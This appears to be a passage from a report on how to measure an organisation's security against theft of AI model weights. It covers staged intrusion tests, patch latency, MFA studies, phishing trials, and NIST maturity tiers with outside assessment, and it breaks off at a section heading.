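An industry median is weak evidence about a particular developer, which may be much better or worse than Mandiant's clients. The developer can measure its own detection latency by staging intrusions. In its executive edition, Mandiant advises organisations to do this by hiring red teams and timing how long their security staff take to detect and respond to current attack techniques.

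A staged intrusion has a known start time, so testers can measure how long detection took even if the logs are short. They can also measure response time, which dwell time leaves out. Most importantly, they know about the intrusions that the defenders miss.

Suppose a red team stages ten intrusions and leaves each running for up to 30 days. The defenders find six of them, after 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 9 and 20 hours, and never notice the other four. Incident records would contain only the six, with a median detection time of 3 hours. The median for all ten is 14.5 hours, but the more useful result is that 40% of the intrusions went undetected for the full 30 days.

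A developer should report the share of intrusions it stops within a fixed time rather than an average latency, because the average can't be calculated when some tests end without detection. The fixed time could be the shortest time an intruder would need to copy the weights under the egress limit. If the defenders stopped 17 of 20 staged intrusions in that time, the measured rate would be 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 85%, they would have to stop 19 out of 19. To show that it is at least 99%, they would have to stop 299 out of 299.

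A large company can afford nineteen staged intrusions, but not the 18,400 person-days of failed attacks that a similar claim about time to compromise could require. The tests have to be realistic. Security staff who know about an exercise will watch more closely, so only a few managers should know the dates. The testers should also behave like real attackers. CrowdStrike reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, because attackers used valid passwords and approved connections that looked like normal activity.

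The calculation also assumes that the staged intrusions are a random sample of the attacks the developer will face. Red teams can approximate such a sample for criminals, whose methods investigators see every week. They have much less evidence about state attackers, whose best methods may never have appeared in an investigation. A developer that stopped 19 intruders using stolen employee passwords would learn little about whether it could stop a spy who enters through an unknown flaw in a router that sends no logs to the security team.

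## Operational indicators: patch latency, MFA coverage and phishing click rates

Staged intrusions take time and money to arrange, so organisations often judge their security by figures their everyday tools already produce. Common ones are the time taken to fix known flaws, the share of accounts that MFA protects, and the share of staff who click on a simulated phishing email, a harmless copy of the messages criminals use to steal passwords or plant malware. All three mainly concern entry, the first stage of an intrusion.

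### Patch latency

Patch latency is the time an organisation takes to fix a software flaw after it becomes known. The measurement can start when the developer releases the fix, when a scanner finds the flaw on one of the organisation's machines, or when somebody reports that attackers are using it.

Since 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a list of flaws that attackers are using, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. It also ordered federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates and report their progress, but did not penalise those that were late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a new directive that demands faster work on high-risk flaws and lets agencies defer the rest. According to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*,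 the deadline now depends on how exposed the machine is, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much damage the flaw allows. The security company Tenable counts 16 tiers of deadline. Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and check whether an intruder has already used them.

The best data on how fast organisations fix listed flaws come from Verizon, a telecoms company that publishes a yearly study of breaches using data from almost a hundred contributors. One contributor, Qualys, supplied more than a billion records from four years, each covering one instance of a flaw on one machine. Verizon used them to draw a survival curve, which in medicine shows what share of patients are still alive after a given time. Verizon's curve shows what share of instances are still open at weekly intervals after CISA lists the flaw. Unlike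 an average of repair times, it includes flaws that nobody has fixed.

CISO Platform reports that 60% to 70% of instances are still open after seven days. Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the share still open at later dates, and Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) adds figures for whole organisations.

| Measure for KEV flaws | 2024 | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
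| Share of flaws that organisations fully fixed | 38% | 26% | Verizon |
| Median time to fix a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days | Verizon |
| Median time from detecting an instance to closing it | 9 days | 9 days | Abbasi |
| Instances still open 28 days after listing | 27% | 35% | Abbasi |
| Instances fixed before listing | 16.6% | 12.1% | Abbasi |

The 2025 medians of 9 and 43 days come from overlapping data, and they probably differ because they count different things. If a company has a flaw on 1,000 laptops and fixes 990 of them within nine days, a typical instance closes quickly, but the flaw is not fully fixed until the last ten are, and an attacker needs only one of those. The 43-day median also presumably leaves out flaws that organisations never finished fixing, since they finished only 26%.

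A median delay doesn't show how many flaws are open at once. According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, the median organisation had 16 listed flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11. If the flaws arrive evenly through the year and each takes the median time to fix, the average number open at any moment is

flaws per year × days to fix / 365

which gives 1.0 for 2024 and 1.9 for 2025. The median delay rose by a third, but exposure nearly doubled. The true figures are probably higher, because so many flaws stay open for longer than the median.

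The number of flaws is still growing. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to the catalogue in 2026 up to 27 November, 45% more than its comparison figure for 2025. AI is also finding flaws that need patching, including 271 in the Firefox browser that Eclypsium, another security company, attributes to Claude Mythos. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's data predate this surge.

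Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw, the most common way in, while the abuse of stolen credentials fell to 13%. These figures show that attackers use unpatched flaws, but not how much an organisation lowers its risk by patching faster. Measuring that requires comparing breach rates between fast and slow patchers, as insurers can do with their claims data.

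Network edge devices, such as firewalls, routers and remote-login gateways, are a particular worry because they face the internet and often cannot run detection software. They were involved in 5% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 data, up from 1.5% a year earlier, though Eclypsium notes that part of the rise comes from a change in how Verizon classifies remote-access cases. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* covers Verizon's report from the previous year, which found that organisations had fully patched barely half of the edge-device flaws that attackers had exploited, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

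### Attacks that come before the patch

Mandiant estimates time to exploit, the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and fell below zero in 2024, according to Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox* (2026). In 2025 it was −7 days, so on average the first known attack came a week before the patch, too early for faster patching to prevent it.

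The mean can be −7 days even when most flaws are first exploited after their patches are released. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch, a second 10 days after and a third 29 days after. The mean is −7 days, yet a company that installs every patch within a week is vulnerable to only one of the three first attacks. Fast patching also helps with the early flaw, because other attackers may start using it once the patch draws attention to it.

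The benefit of fast patching depends on the attacker. Criminals who scan the internet for old flaws will mostly miss a company that patches within days. A state attacker with a stock of zero-days can get in anyway, and Mandiant reports that espionage groups deliberately target edge devices. Two developers with patch latencies of 2 and 40 days may be equally exposed to the state attacker.

### How patch latency can mislead

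An organisation can report a lower patch latency by starting the count later. Cisco fixed a critical flaw in Expressway, a conferencing product, on 21 October 2026. ThreatRoundup's *CISA Gives Agencies Three Days to Shut the Cisco Expressway Hole* (2026) reports that CISA listed the flaw on 20 November and gave agencies until 23 November to patch it. An agency that patched on the day of the deadline had a latency of three days if counted from the listing, or 33 days if counted from the release of the fix. The Russian security company F6 had already caught intruders using the flaw to take over two internet-facing machines and move on to two internal ones. Patching would not have removed intruders who were already inside, so the directive also requires agencies to search for them.

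The list of machines is just as easy to adjust. A forgotten server that no scanner reaches is never counted as unpatched, so a company with a poor inventory can report better figures than one that scans every machine. Staff can also close the record of a flaw after a partial fix, or leave a difficult machine out of the count by classing it as an approved exception.

### MFA coverage and the Microsoft study

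MFA coverage is the share of accounts that require MFA. The evidence linking it to compromise is much more direct than the evidence for patch latency.

Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, compared business accounts with and without MFA on Microsoft's login service. They started from accounts that showed suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed the logs of a sample of sessions to decide whether an attacker had got in, and confirmed 1,525 compromised accounts with MFA and 15,195 without.

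The specialists could review only a fraction of all accounts, so the researchers needed to estimate how many compromises the review had missed. They used a method from epidemiology for events that people underreport, such as drug use. It starts with a complete count of cases in one group, here the reviewed accounts. Researchers then use a random sample of the whole population to estimate what share of all cases fall in that group, and divide the count by that share to estimate the total.

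| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised accounts found by reviewers | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share of all compromises (95% interval) | 2.20% to 3.01% | 0.18% to 0.26% |
| Estimated compromised accounts in the population | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Estimated risk per account | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The risk reduction is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22%. Much of that comes from the correction for missed cases, which multiplies the count by about 39 for accounts with MFA and by about 466 for accounts without. The published rates imply about 750 million accounts with MFA and 700 million without, so the reviewers found roughly 2 compromised accounts per million with MFA and 22 per million without. Those raw counts give a reduction of about 91%, so MFA looks very effective even without the correction.

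The comparison was not randomised. Administrators decide which accounts need MFA, and an administrator who requires it may also ban weak passwords and close unused accounts. Those measures could explain some of the difference in risk. All the authors worked for Microsoft, which sells the service they studied.

A second part of the study avoids some of these problems. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 that had MFA and on which attackers had tried the stolen password. MFA stopped 98.56% of these attacks, and about 113 succeeded. These attackers already had the right password, so most would presumably have got in without MFA. Text-message codes failed to stop the attacker in 1.66% of cases, and Microsoft's own login app failed in about 1%.

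### Targeted attacks and the quality of MFA

Doerfler and colleagues at Google studied login challenges on consumer accounts in 2019. These challenges are extra checks that a service demands when a login looks unusual. According to Meyer and colleagues, they stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (2021) attributes the first two figures to codes sent by text message.

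Automated attacks take little effort, so they can dominate an average. Suppose that 98% of attacks on a company's accounts are automated, 1.9% are bulk phishing and 0.1% are targeted. With Google's success rates, MFA would stop 99.9% of all attacks but still let through 24% of the targeted ones. If a spy targeted five employees with access to model weights, and each attempt had an independent 24% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time.

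An MFA coverage figure doesn't distinguish between codes sent by text message and newer methods that can resist phishing better. A person can read a texted code to a caller or type it into a fake website, but some hardware keys check the website's address before they respond, so a fake site gets nothing useful.

Attackers can also get around MFA at a company with 100% coverage. After a successful login, a website usually gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in. Anyone who copies the token can use the account without a password or a second check until the token expires. Mandiant reports that attackers steal these tokens, along with long-lived tokens that let one application use another. Other attackers phone a company's help desk and persuade staff to help them past MFA, for example by posing as an employee with a new phone.

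Even high MFA coverage may leave powerful accounts unprotected. A company that covers 4,950 of its 5,000 accounts can report 99%, but the 50 exceptions may include old administrator accounts and accounts that programs use to reach each other's data. The company can raise its score to 100% by leaving those 50 out of the total. It can also count an account as covered once the user has registered a phone, even if logging in never requires it.

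MFA coverage figures usually exclude suppliers' accounts too, so a developer with complete coverage could still lose its weights through a contractor's account. Verizon found that only 23% of third-party organisations running cloud accounts had completely fixed missing or badly configured MFA. They fixed half of the individual MFA problems within a month, but took almost eight months to fix half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions.

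### Phishing click rates

The click rate is the share of employees sent a simulated phishing email who click on it. Companies often combine the test with embedded training, which shows a lesson about phishing to anyone who clicks. Two large randomised trials measured the training's effect, and their results also show that a single click rate provides little information.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months, from July 2019 to October 2020. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails. The company assigned employees at random to groups that differed in whether a warning appeared above the email, whether clicking led to a training page, and whether people who reported an email got feedback.

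Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails, and 32.1% of employees clicked at least once. That is fairly close to the 37% who would have clicked at least once if every employee had had the same 5.67% chance of clicking each email, so the clicks did not come only from a few careless employees. About three-quarters of clicks led to a dangerous action, such as entering a password or enabling a harmful attachment.

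The training did not help. Employees in the training groups clicked 3,593 times, 16% more than the 3,087 clicks in the equally large control groups. Lain and colleagues suggest that the training may have given people a false sense of security. They stress that the result applies to this way of delivering training, in which employees could close the page without reading it. Simple warnings on suspicious emails worked much better, cutting clicks from 3,964 to 1,427.

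*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an eight-month trial in 2023 with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The trial compared four kinds of embedded training with a control group that saw only an error page. Across ten simulated phishing emails, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. Employees who had recently finished the yearly security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

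More than half of the embedded training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later tests, though Ho and colleagues could not rule out that careful people were more likely to finish. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later trial by Lain and colleagues, training brought small improvements, but emails that only warned of consequences for future failures worked just as well.

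### How the lure sets the score

In San Diego, the wording of the email affected failure rates far more than the training did. The table gives the failure rates for six of the ten lures, averaged over everyone who received them.

| Subject of the simulated email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 7.6% |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
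| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

The gap between the weakest and strongest lures is 29 percentage points, about 17 times the average effect of training. A company that tested its staff with the vacation email in January and the password email in June could report a fall from 31% to 2% even if nobody had learned anything. Real attackers choose their own lures and can keep trying new ones, so neither number is the company's true click rate. By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

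A low click rate does not keep attackers out of a large company. If 5,000 employees receive an email and each has an independent 2% chance of clicking, the expected number of clicks is 100, and the probability that nobody clicks is 0.98⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10⁴³. An attacker needs to reach 228 people for a 99% chance of at least one click. If the company halves its click rate to 1%, the attacker needs to reach 459, and sending the extra 231 emails costs almost nothing.

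The same arithmetic can help the defender. Lain's participants could report suspicious emails with a button, and they reported about 9.4% of the simulated ones. At that rate, a campaign sent to 5,000 people would produce about 470 reports, and Lain and colleagues found that the first reports can reveal a new campaign within minutes. If the attacker writes to only 20 people, the chance of at least one click at a 2% rate is 33%, and the chance of at least one report is 86%. So the time to the first report, together with how quickly security staff then block the email and reset passwords, is probably a better indicator than the click rate. It also measures detection latency directly, though only for phishing.

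Neither trial measured breaches. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Kweon and colleagues of 7,089 Korean organisations, in which those that spent more time on security training tended to have fewer incidents. Organisations that invest heavily in training may also have better defences overall, so this correlation is weak evidence that training itself reduces incidents.

Email tests also miss a growing share of attacks. Mandiant found that email phishing was the way in for only 6% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025, while voice phishing, in which the attacker phones the victim, accounted for 11%. Verizon puts all phishing at 16% of breaches in its much larger collection, so the share depends on which cases are counted. In Verizon's phishing simulation data, the median success rate was 40% higher for phone calls and text messages than for email, but this comes from just 35 campaigns. A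 company with a low email click rate could still have a help desk that resets passwords without checking who is calling.

### What happens when an indicator becomes a target

An indicator gets less informative when people are rewarded for improving it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. If a security manager's bonus depends on a click rate below 3%, the simplest way to earn it is to make the test emails easier to spot. A deadline for patching listed flaws can lead a team to neglect dangerous flaws that are not yet listed. A team can meet a requirement for full MFA coverage with text-message codes instead of hardware keys, although the codes are easier to steal.

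This can happen without anyone cheating. A manager may avoid the vacation email because it upsets staff, and an engineer may patch the easiest machines first. Lain's partner company cancelled one simulated email, in which a fraudster posed as the chief executive, because it caused too much confusion, a constraint that real fraudsters don't face.

An outside assessor can reduce these problems by making these choices instead of the organisation. The assessor could scan the network for missing machines, measure patch latency from the date the fix is released, and check a random sample of accounts to see whether logging in requires a second factor. For phishing, the assessor could use the same set of lures at every company, keep them secret beforehand, and include phone calls to the help desk. This would make scores more comparable, but they would still cover only the attacks tested.

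Defenders of these indicators can reply that they are good at exposing neglect and were never meant to measure resistance to spies. If a developer leaves a known firewall flaw unpatched for six months, or lets administrators log in with only a password, the problem is obvious without a model of attacker cost. Gaming makes scores look better, rarely worse, so a bad score remains informative even when a good one is not.

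Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all developers run their security well and 95% of those get a good score. Of the careless half, 60% also get a good score, some of them by gaming the indicators. A good score then raises the probability that a developer is well run only from 50% to 61%, while a bad score lowers it to 11%. An assessor could reasonably refuse a certificate because of a bad score, but would need much stronger evidence than a good score to grant one.

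## Maturity tiers and self-assessment

A maturity model grades how consistently an organisation manages its security, usually on a scale from improvised work to a written routine that staff follow, measure and improve. A single indicator does not measure this consistency. For example, a determined engineer can bring a company's MFA coverage to 99% in a month, and the figure can fall again after that engineer leaves.

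### Origins in software development

In the 1980s, the US Defense Department wanted to know which contractors were likely to deliver working software on time. It funded the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers developed the Capability Maturity Model. At the first of its five levels, Initial, a project succeeds if it happens to have talented people. At Repeatable, a team can reuse what worked on a similar project. At Defined, the whole organisation follows a standard process, and at Managed and Optimizing it measures that process and uses the results to improve it. The premise is that a more repeatable process leads to a better product.

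There is good reason to expect something similar in security. A company that patches 990 laptops and forgets ten, or protects 4,950 accounts and exempts fifty, has a problem with consistency. But software developers learn fairly soon whether their process works, because customers report faults, while a security team can faithfully follow a poor process for years without finding out. Attackers also look for the one department that ignores the process, so the typical department's habits matter less than they do in software.

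### The four NIST tiers

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes that a security programme should achieve, such as containing incidents and checking backups before restoring from them. Version 2.0 (NIST, 2024) groups them into 22 categories under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An organisation records which outcomes it achieves now and which it wants to achieve, and can use four tiers to describe how rigorously it manages cybersecurity risk.

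| Tier | Managing risk inside the organisation | Managing risk from suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Partial | Staff deal with risks irregularly, case by case | The organisation is generally unaware of the risks |
| 2, Risk Informed | Managers approve practices, but these may not be policy for the whole organisation | The organisation knows of the risks but does not respond consistently |
| 3, Repeatable | Staff follow formal policies, which the organisation reviews and updates | Written agreements set requirements, and the organisation monitors them |
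| 4, Adaptive | Executives weigh security alongside financial risk, and practices change with lessons learned and predictive indicators | The organisation acts on real-time or nearly real-time information |

The tiers grade the rigour of governance and management. None of them refers to a class of attacker, an attacker cost or a time to compromise. Tier 4 comes closest by requiring a timely and effective response to "evolving, sophisticated threats", but it does not specify which threats or how fast the response must be. A developer could meet the whole Tier 4 description and still lose its weights to a state attacker. RAND's SL1 to SL5, by contrast, start from the attackers that each level should stop.

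NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework FAQs Framework Components*, first posted in 2015, said that the tiers "are not intended to be maturity levels", and NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Version 1.1* (2018) repeated the point. In a January 2023 paper on the coming revision, NIST acknowledged that some organisations used the tiers to help measure maturity, while others used them to set goals or describe their security to outsiders. It promised to explain how the tiers relate to maturity models, but declined to provide a distinct maturity model or a single method of assessment. CISA (2023) replied that many public and private organisations were stressing the need for maturity models, and encouraged a discussion of what maturity means. Version 2.0 no longer includes the disclaimer in its description of the tiers.

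Packt's *Tiers*, a chapter from a book on the framework, notes that auditing firms tend to grade it on the scale of the Capability Maturity Model Integration, the successor to the software model, and that this changes the framework's original purpose. SCF Council's *Why Are NIST CSF Tiers Not A Maturity Model?* roughly matches the four tiers to levels 1 to 4 of the council's own scale, which runs from 0 (not performed) to 5 (continuously improving). The council objects that NIST has set no criteria for deciding which tier an organisation is in. It has an interest in saying so because it promotes a rival scheme, but the objection is fair, since NIST itself labels its tier descriptions "notional".

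A later guide from NIST (2024) gives organisations even more freedom, letting them adopt the published tier descriptions, customise them or write new ones. It also treats a tier mainly as a target. In its example, leaders decide that Tier 2 is appropriate for the identify and protect functions, and staff then record how far current practice meets the Tier 2 description and what they must improve to meet it fully. A company at Tier 2 may therefore have done what its leaders intended. An outsider can learn little from a company's claim to be at Tier 3 without knowing which description it used and which part of the business it graded.

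### Other maturity models

US government bodies run several schemes that are stricter about either the criteria or the assessor. The Energy Department's Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2) began as a tool for electricity companies. The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) for its contractors. CISA's model covers zero trust, an approach in which a network checks every request for access instead of trusting anyone already inside. Inspectors general, the independent watchdogs attached to federal agencies, also grade those agencies every year.

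| Scheme | Grades | Who assigns them |
|---|---|---|
| C2M2 | Levels 0 to 3 in each of ten areas | The organisation itself |
| CMMC | Levels 1 to 3 | The contractor, an accredited outside assessor or the government, depending on the level and contract |
| CISA's zero trust model | Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal, in five areas | The agency itself |
| Federal agency ratings | Ad Hoc, Defined, Consistently Implemented, Managed and Measurable, and Optimized | The agency's inspector general |

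CMMC is the closest of these to a certificate. Level 2 requires contractors to meet 110 published security requirements, and Level 3 adds 24 more, meant to protect against well-resourced attackers such as states. An assessor checks whether the contractor meets each requirement, which is correctness in Jansen's sense, but does not measure whether such an attacker would fail. Despite its name, CMMC also now measures little about maturity, because the Defense Department removed the separate requirements for mature processes when it revised the original version.

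### Averaging the grades

Organisations often grade several practices and report the average. Suppose two companies grade five practices from 1 to 4, using NIST's tiers.

| Practice | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Login security | 3 | 4 |
| Patching | 3 | 4 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 3 |
| Staff training | 3 | 3 |
| Control of suppliers' access | 3 | 1 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** |

Company B has no list of the suppliers that can reach its network. One supplier still has an account that can read the model weights, and only a password protects that account. Company A found and closed a similar account last year. An attacker who buys the supplier's leaked password can get into B but not A, though both companies report a maturity score of 3.

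This is common with averages. There are 101 ways to grade five practices from 1 to 4 so that the average is exactly 3, and 50 of them include at least one practice at Tier 1. In an average, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, but an attacker can still exploit the weak area. Good patching, for example, won't stop someone who logs in through a supplier's account.

Because the tiers are ordinal, the tie between A and B also depends on how the tiers are numbered. Numbering them 1, 2, 3 and 5 would put B ahead, while 0, 2, 3 and 4 would put A ahead. Averages also make progress hard to judge. B could raise its average to 3.2 by improving staff training from 3 to 4 or supplier control from 1 to 2, but only the second change would address the open account.

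Other ways to combine grades can give very different results. Before moving to averages, inspectors general graded an agency in each area by the level it received most often, with ties going to the higher level. By that rule, B would score 4 and outrank A. C2M2 is stricter, because an organisation reaches a level in an area only if it carries out the practices at that level and every level below. If the five practices formed a single area, a similar rule would give A a 3 and B a 1.

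The lowest grade is a better warning than the average because attackers look for the weakest point, but it can also mislead. Company A could have a Tier 3 routine for suppliers and still have missed one old account, because the grade describes the routine and not each account. Company B's Tier 1 grade would matter much less if no supplier could get near the weights. Finding out whether a path to the weights is open requires a map of the network or someone who tries to follow the path.

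### Self-ratings and outside assessment

Security managers tend to be confident in their own programmes. In a recent survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 85% of respondents were somewhat or very confident in their organisation's security strategy. ESI ThoughtLab's *Driving Cybersecurity Performance* (2020), a survey of executives at 1,009 companies, found that the average company put its chance of a moderate or serious breach in the coming year at 45%. ESI ThoughtLab itself estimated the chance at between 62% and 86%. This suggests overconfidence, although ESI ThoughtLab's range comes from a model rather than from breaches recorded that year.

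The Defense Department has more direct evidence that self-reported compliance can be wrong. It had relied on contractors to report their own compliance with its security requirements. In 2019, its inspector general examined a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently use required controls, including MFA and strong passwords. The department announced CMMC's outside assessments the same year. The inspector general's finding concerns specific controls and does not provide an error rate for maturity grades.

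Two surveys from early 2020 offer a rougher check, because both graded companies partly or wholly on the NIST framework's functions. ESI ThoughtLab ran one, and AT&T's security business ran the other with the research firm Enterprise Strategy Group (ESG). AT&T Cybersecurity's *A benchmark report exploring the impact of cybersecurity maturity on business* describes the second survey, and IT Security Guru's *Commitment to strong security leads to business benefit* (2020) gives that survey's results by industry.

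| | AT&T and ESG | ESI ThoughtLab |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 500 security professionals in North America | Executives at 1,009 companies in 19 countries |
| Companies with the top grade | 20% | 16% |
| Technology companies with the top grade | 29% | 12% |
| Financial companies with the top grade | 11% | 29% |
| Effect of company size | Same median size at every level | 9% of the smallest and 26% of the largest had the top grade |

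The two surveys almost reverse the positions of technology and finance, so they disagree about which sector has the more mature security. They also disagree about how much resources matter. Lancaster (2020), in *The relationship between security maturity and business enablement*, inferred from the AT&T data that good security depends less on resources than on planning and culture, while the ESI data suggest that size helps a good deal. Different samples and scoring methods explain some of these disagreements. ESI ThoughtLab averaged the self-rating with self-reported results and with a rating based on outside data.

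Outside assessors would remove some of the bias, but they also have to agree with one another. Suppose that two assessors each grade a company on all 22 categories of the NIST framework, and both place half of the categories at Tier 2 and half at Tier 3. They agree on 16 categories, or 73%. That sounds good, but they would agree on about 50% by chance. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

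κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50, or about 0.45, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. There appears to be no such published figure for the NIST tiers, and one would be hard to interpret unless every assessor used the same descriptions.

Assessors can also agree because they share an incentive to inflate grades. The SCF Council warns that they may feel pressure from management to report a higher grade than the evidence supports, and argues that doing so knowingly is fraud. If every assessor depends on the company for the next contract, their grades may match closely and all be too high.

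### Do higher grades go with fewer breaches?

No published study appears to have tested whether organisations at higher NIST tiers later have fewer breaches. The existing evidence comes from surveys that compare respondents' self-rated maturity with their other answers.

AT&T and ESG set out to test whether companies that follow the framework more closely are more secure. They divided respondents into "emerging", "following" and "leading" groups of 40%, 40% and 20%. These round shares may mean that the researchers set the cut-offs by rank, in which case "leading" only means the top fifth of this sample. IT Security Guru reports that at 55% of leading organisations, other departments saw the security team as helping the business, but the respondents were security professionals describing how their colleagues saw them. Only 40% of leading organisations could deal with around 90% of their security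 alerts each month, so even in the top group an alert about an intruder might well go unread. The published summaries do not give breach rates for the three groups.

ESI ThoughtLab did ask about breaches. Of the 151 companies whose self-ratings made them leaders on the NIST framework, it found that only 64, or 42%, were also in the top two of four classes for effectiveness. It concluded that compliance with the framework is not enough. That may be true, but the 42% should be compared with the rate among companies that were not NIST leaders. Another 156 of those were effective, which is 25% of the remaining 626 if the analysis covered the 777 companies that ESI ThoughtLab graded on all its measures. On that assumption, NIST leaders were about 1.7 times as likely as the others to be effective, which is modest evidence in favour of the framework.

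The definition of effectiveness weakens that evidence. ESI ThoughtLab based it on companies' own reports of the ratio of successful to attempted attacks, the average cost of a breach, and the time taken to find, contain and recover from an attack. Suppose a company notices 60 attempted attacks a year, 20 of which succeed. If better monitoring lets it notice 200 attempts, with the same 20 successes, its ratio falls from 33% to 10% although attackers get in just as often. Most of the breaches were also small. The average company reported about 28, and only around 1% of all breaches caused substantial losses and required disclosure.

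A more general problem is that the same person supplied both the maturity rating and the results. Even if maturity made no difference and every company suffered ten incidents a year, optimistic managers might rate their companies at Tier 3 and remember six incidents, while pessimistic managers might choose Tier 2 and remember twelve. The survey would then show half as many incidents at Tier 3, entirely because of the managers' temperaments.

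The overlap is sometimes part of the design. The consultancy EY sorts companies into "Secure Creators" and "Prone Enterprises" based on their leaders' own evaluations, which include the number of incidents and the average times to detect and respond. A finding that Secure Creators have fewer incidents would therefore be true largely by definition.

### Why better programmes can report more incidents

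Counting incidents from records instead of memory would keep the manager's mood from affecting the result, but it can introduce the opposite bias. Suppose a mature company suffers 10 intrusions and detects 80% of them, while a careless one suffers 20 and detects 20%. The mature company would report eight incidents and the careless one four, so the safer company would appear to have twice as many incidents.

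S&P Global (2026) scored the security programmes of 11,765 public companies from 0 to 100. Companies that disclosed breaches scored higher on average than those that reported having none, and companies that disclosed nothing about breaches scored lowest. The pattern held in most sectors. S&P Global scored companies on what they disclosed and gave zero where relevant information was missing, so an open company tends both to score well and to admit to breaches. Large companies may also publish more and attract more attacks.

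Federal agencies look like a better place to test whether grades predict incidents, because inspectors general assign the grades and agencies must report their incidents. The White House budget office has published both in its yearly reports on agency security, but these figures have not established that better-rated agencies suffer fewer incidents. A simple comparison would again be unreliable, because an agency with poor monitoring can have a bad grade and still report few incidents. Agencies also differ enormously in size and in how much foreign spies want their data.

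A proper test would have independent assessors grade companies against the same written criteria, then track their breaches for several years using records from another source. If 4% of companies at Tier 2 and 2% of companies at Tier 3 suffered a serious breach each year, a one-year study would need about 1,100 companies at each tier for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. AT&T and ESG had about 100 respondents in their leading group. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so researchers would have to study other companies, which mostly face criminals, and assume that the result also holds for state attackers.

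### The case for tiers as a management tool

NIST could reasonably reply that it never offered the tiers as a forecast. It encourages organisations to move up a tier when their risks or legal duties require it, or when the benefit justifies the cost. According to its current guidance, NIST does not certify use of the framework, has no plans to start, and recommends no specific model for measuring whether the framework works.

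The tiers can be useful to managers even if they don't predict anything. An executive who learns that the company handles suppliers at Tier 1 and patching at Tier 4 knows where to spend the next budget, if the two tiers are reported separately rather than averaged. A security chief can show the board that a practice that depended on one person last year is now written policy. Comparing a company with its own past also avoids much of the confusion caused by different definitions, as long as the same people apply the same descriptions each time.

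Self-assigned grades become less reliable when outsiders use them. Managers who grade themselves privately have some reason to be honest, because an inflated grade hides problems they would like to fix. But if a customer buys only from companies at Tier 3 or above, or an insurer uses similar questions to set premiums, the same managers have a reason to choose Tier 3. According to NIST, some companies already require their suppliers to use the framework.

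Evidence of consistent practice could still support a claim about model weights when combined with direct tests. Suppose a developer's defenders stop all 19 staged intrusions in June. That result is weak evidence about December if the team's success depended on two experts who left in August. An assessor who finds a written procedure, trained replacements and regular drills has better reason to believe the June result still holds.

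## Forecasting breaches from outside scans and security ratings

An insurer or customer who doubts a company's self-assessment can scan its network from the internet without the company's help. Several firms sell security ratings based on such scans. Researchers have compared both the ratings and raw scan data with recorded breaches. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for the NIST tiers.

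### What outsiders can observe

Every device that connects directly to the internet uses an IP address, a number other machines use to send it data. A scanner contacts millions of these addresses and records the replies. It can find open ports, the numbered channels on which a machine accepts connections, including those that let anyone try to log in to a database. It can also check a website's certificate, the file that proves the site's identity, and often identify patches that a server lacks.

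Traffic leaving a network provides more evidence. Blacklists record IP addresses that have sent spam or hosted phishing pages. Researchers can also register the domains that a piece of malware will contact for instructions, then record which machines connect.

SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* describes how rating firms map the addresses and web domains a company uses, record what they observe there, and assign scores based on those observations and their correlation with incidents. The firms keep their exact formulas secret, according to *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the calculation.

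Scans cover many companies but do not observe security controls directly, as Hajizada, Adams and Moore (2024) point out in *Construction and Analysis of a Large-Scale Firm-Level Cybersecurity Posture Dataset*. A scanner can detect an unpatched web server, but usually not whether anyone responds to alarms at night.

### Liu and colleagues' classifier

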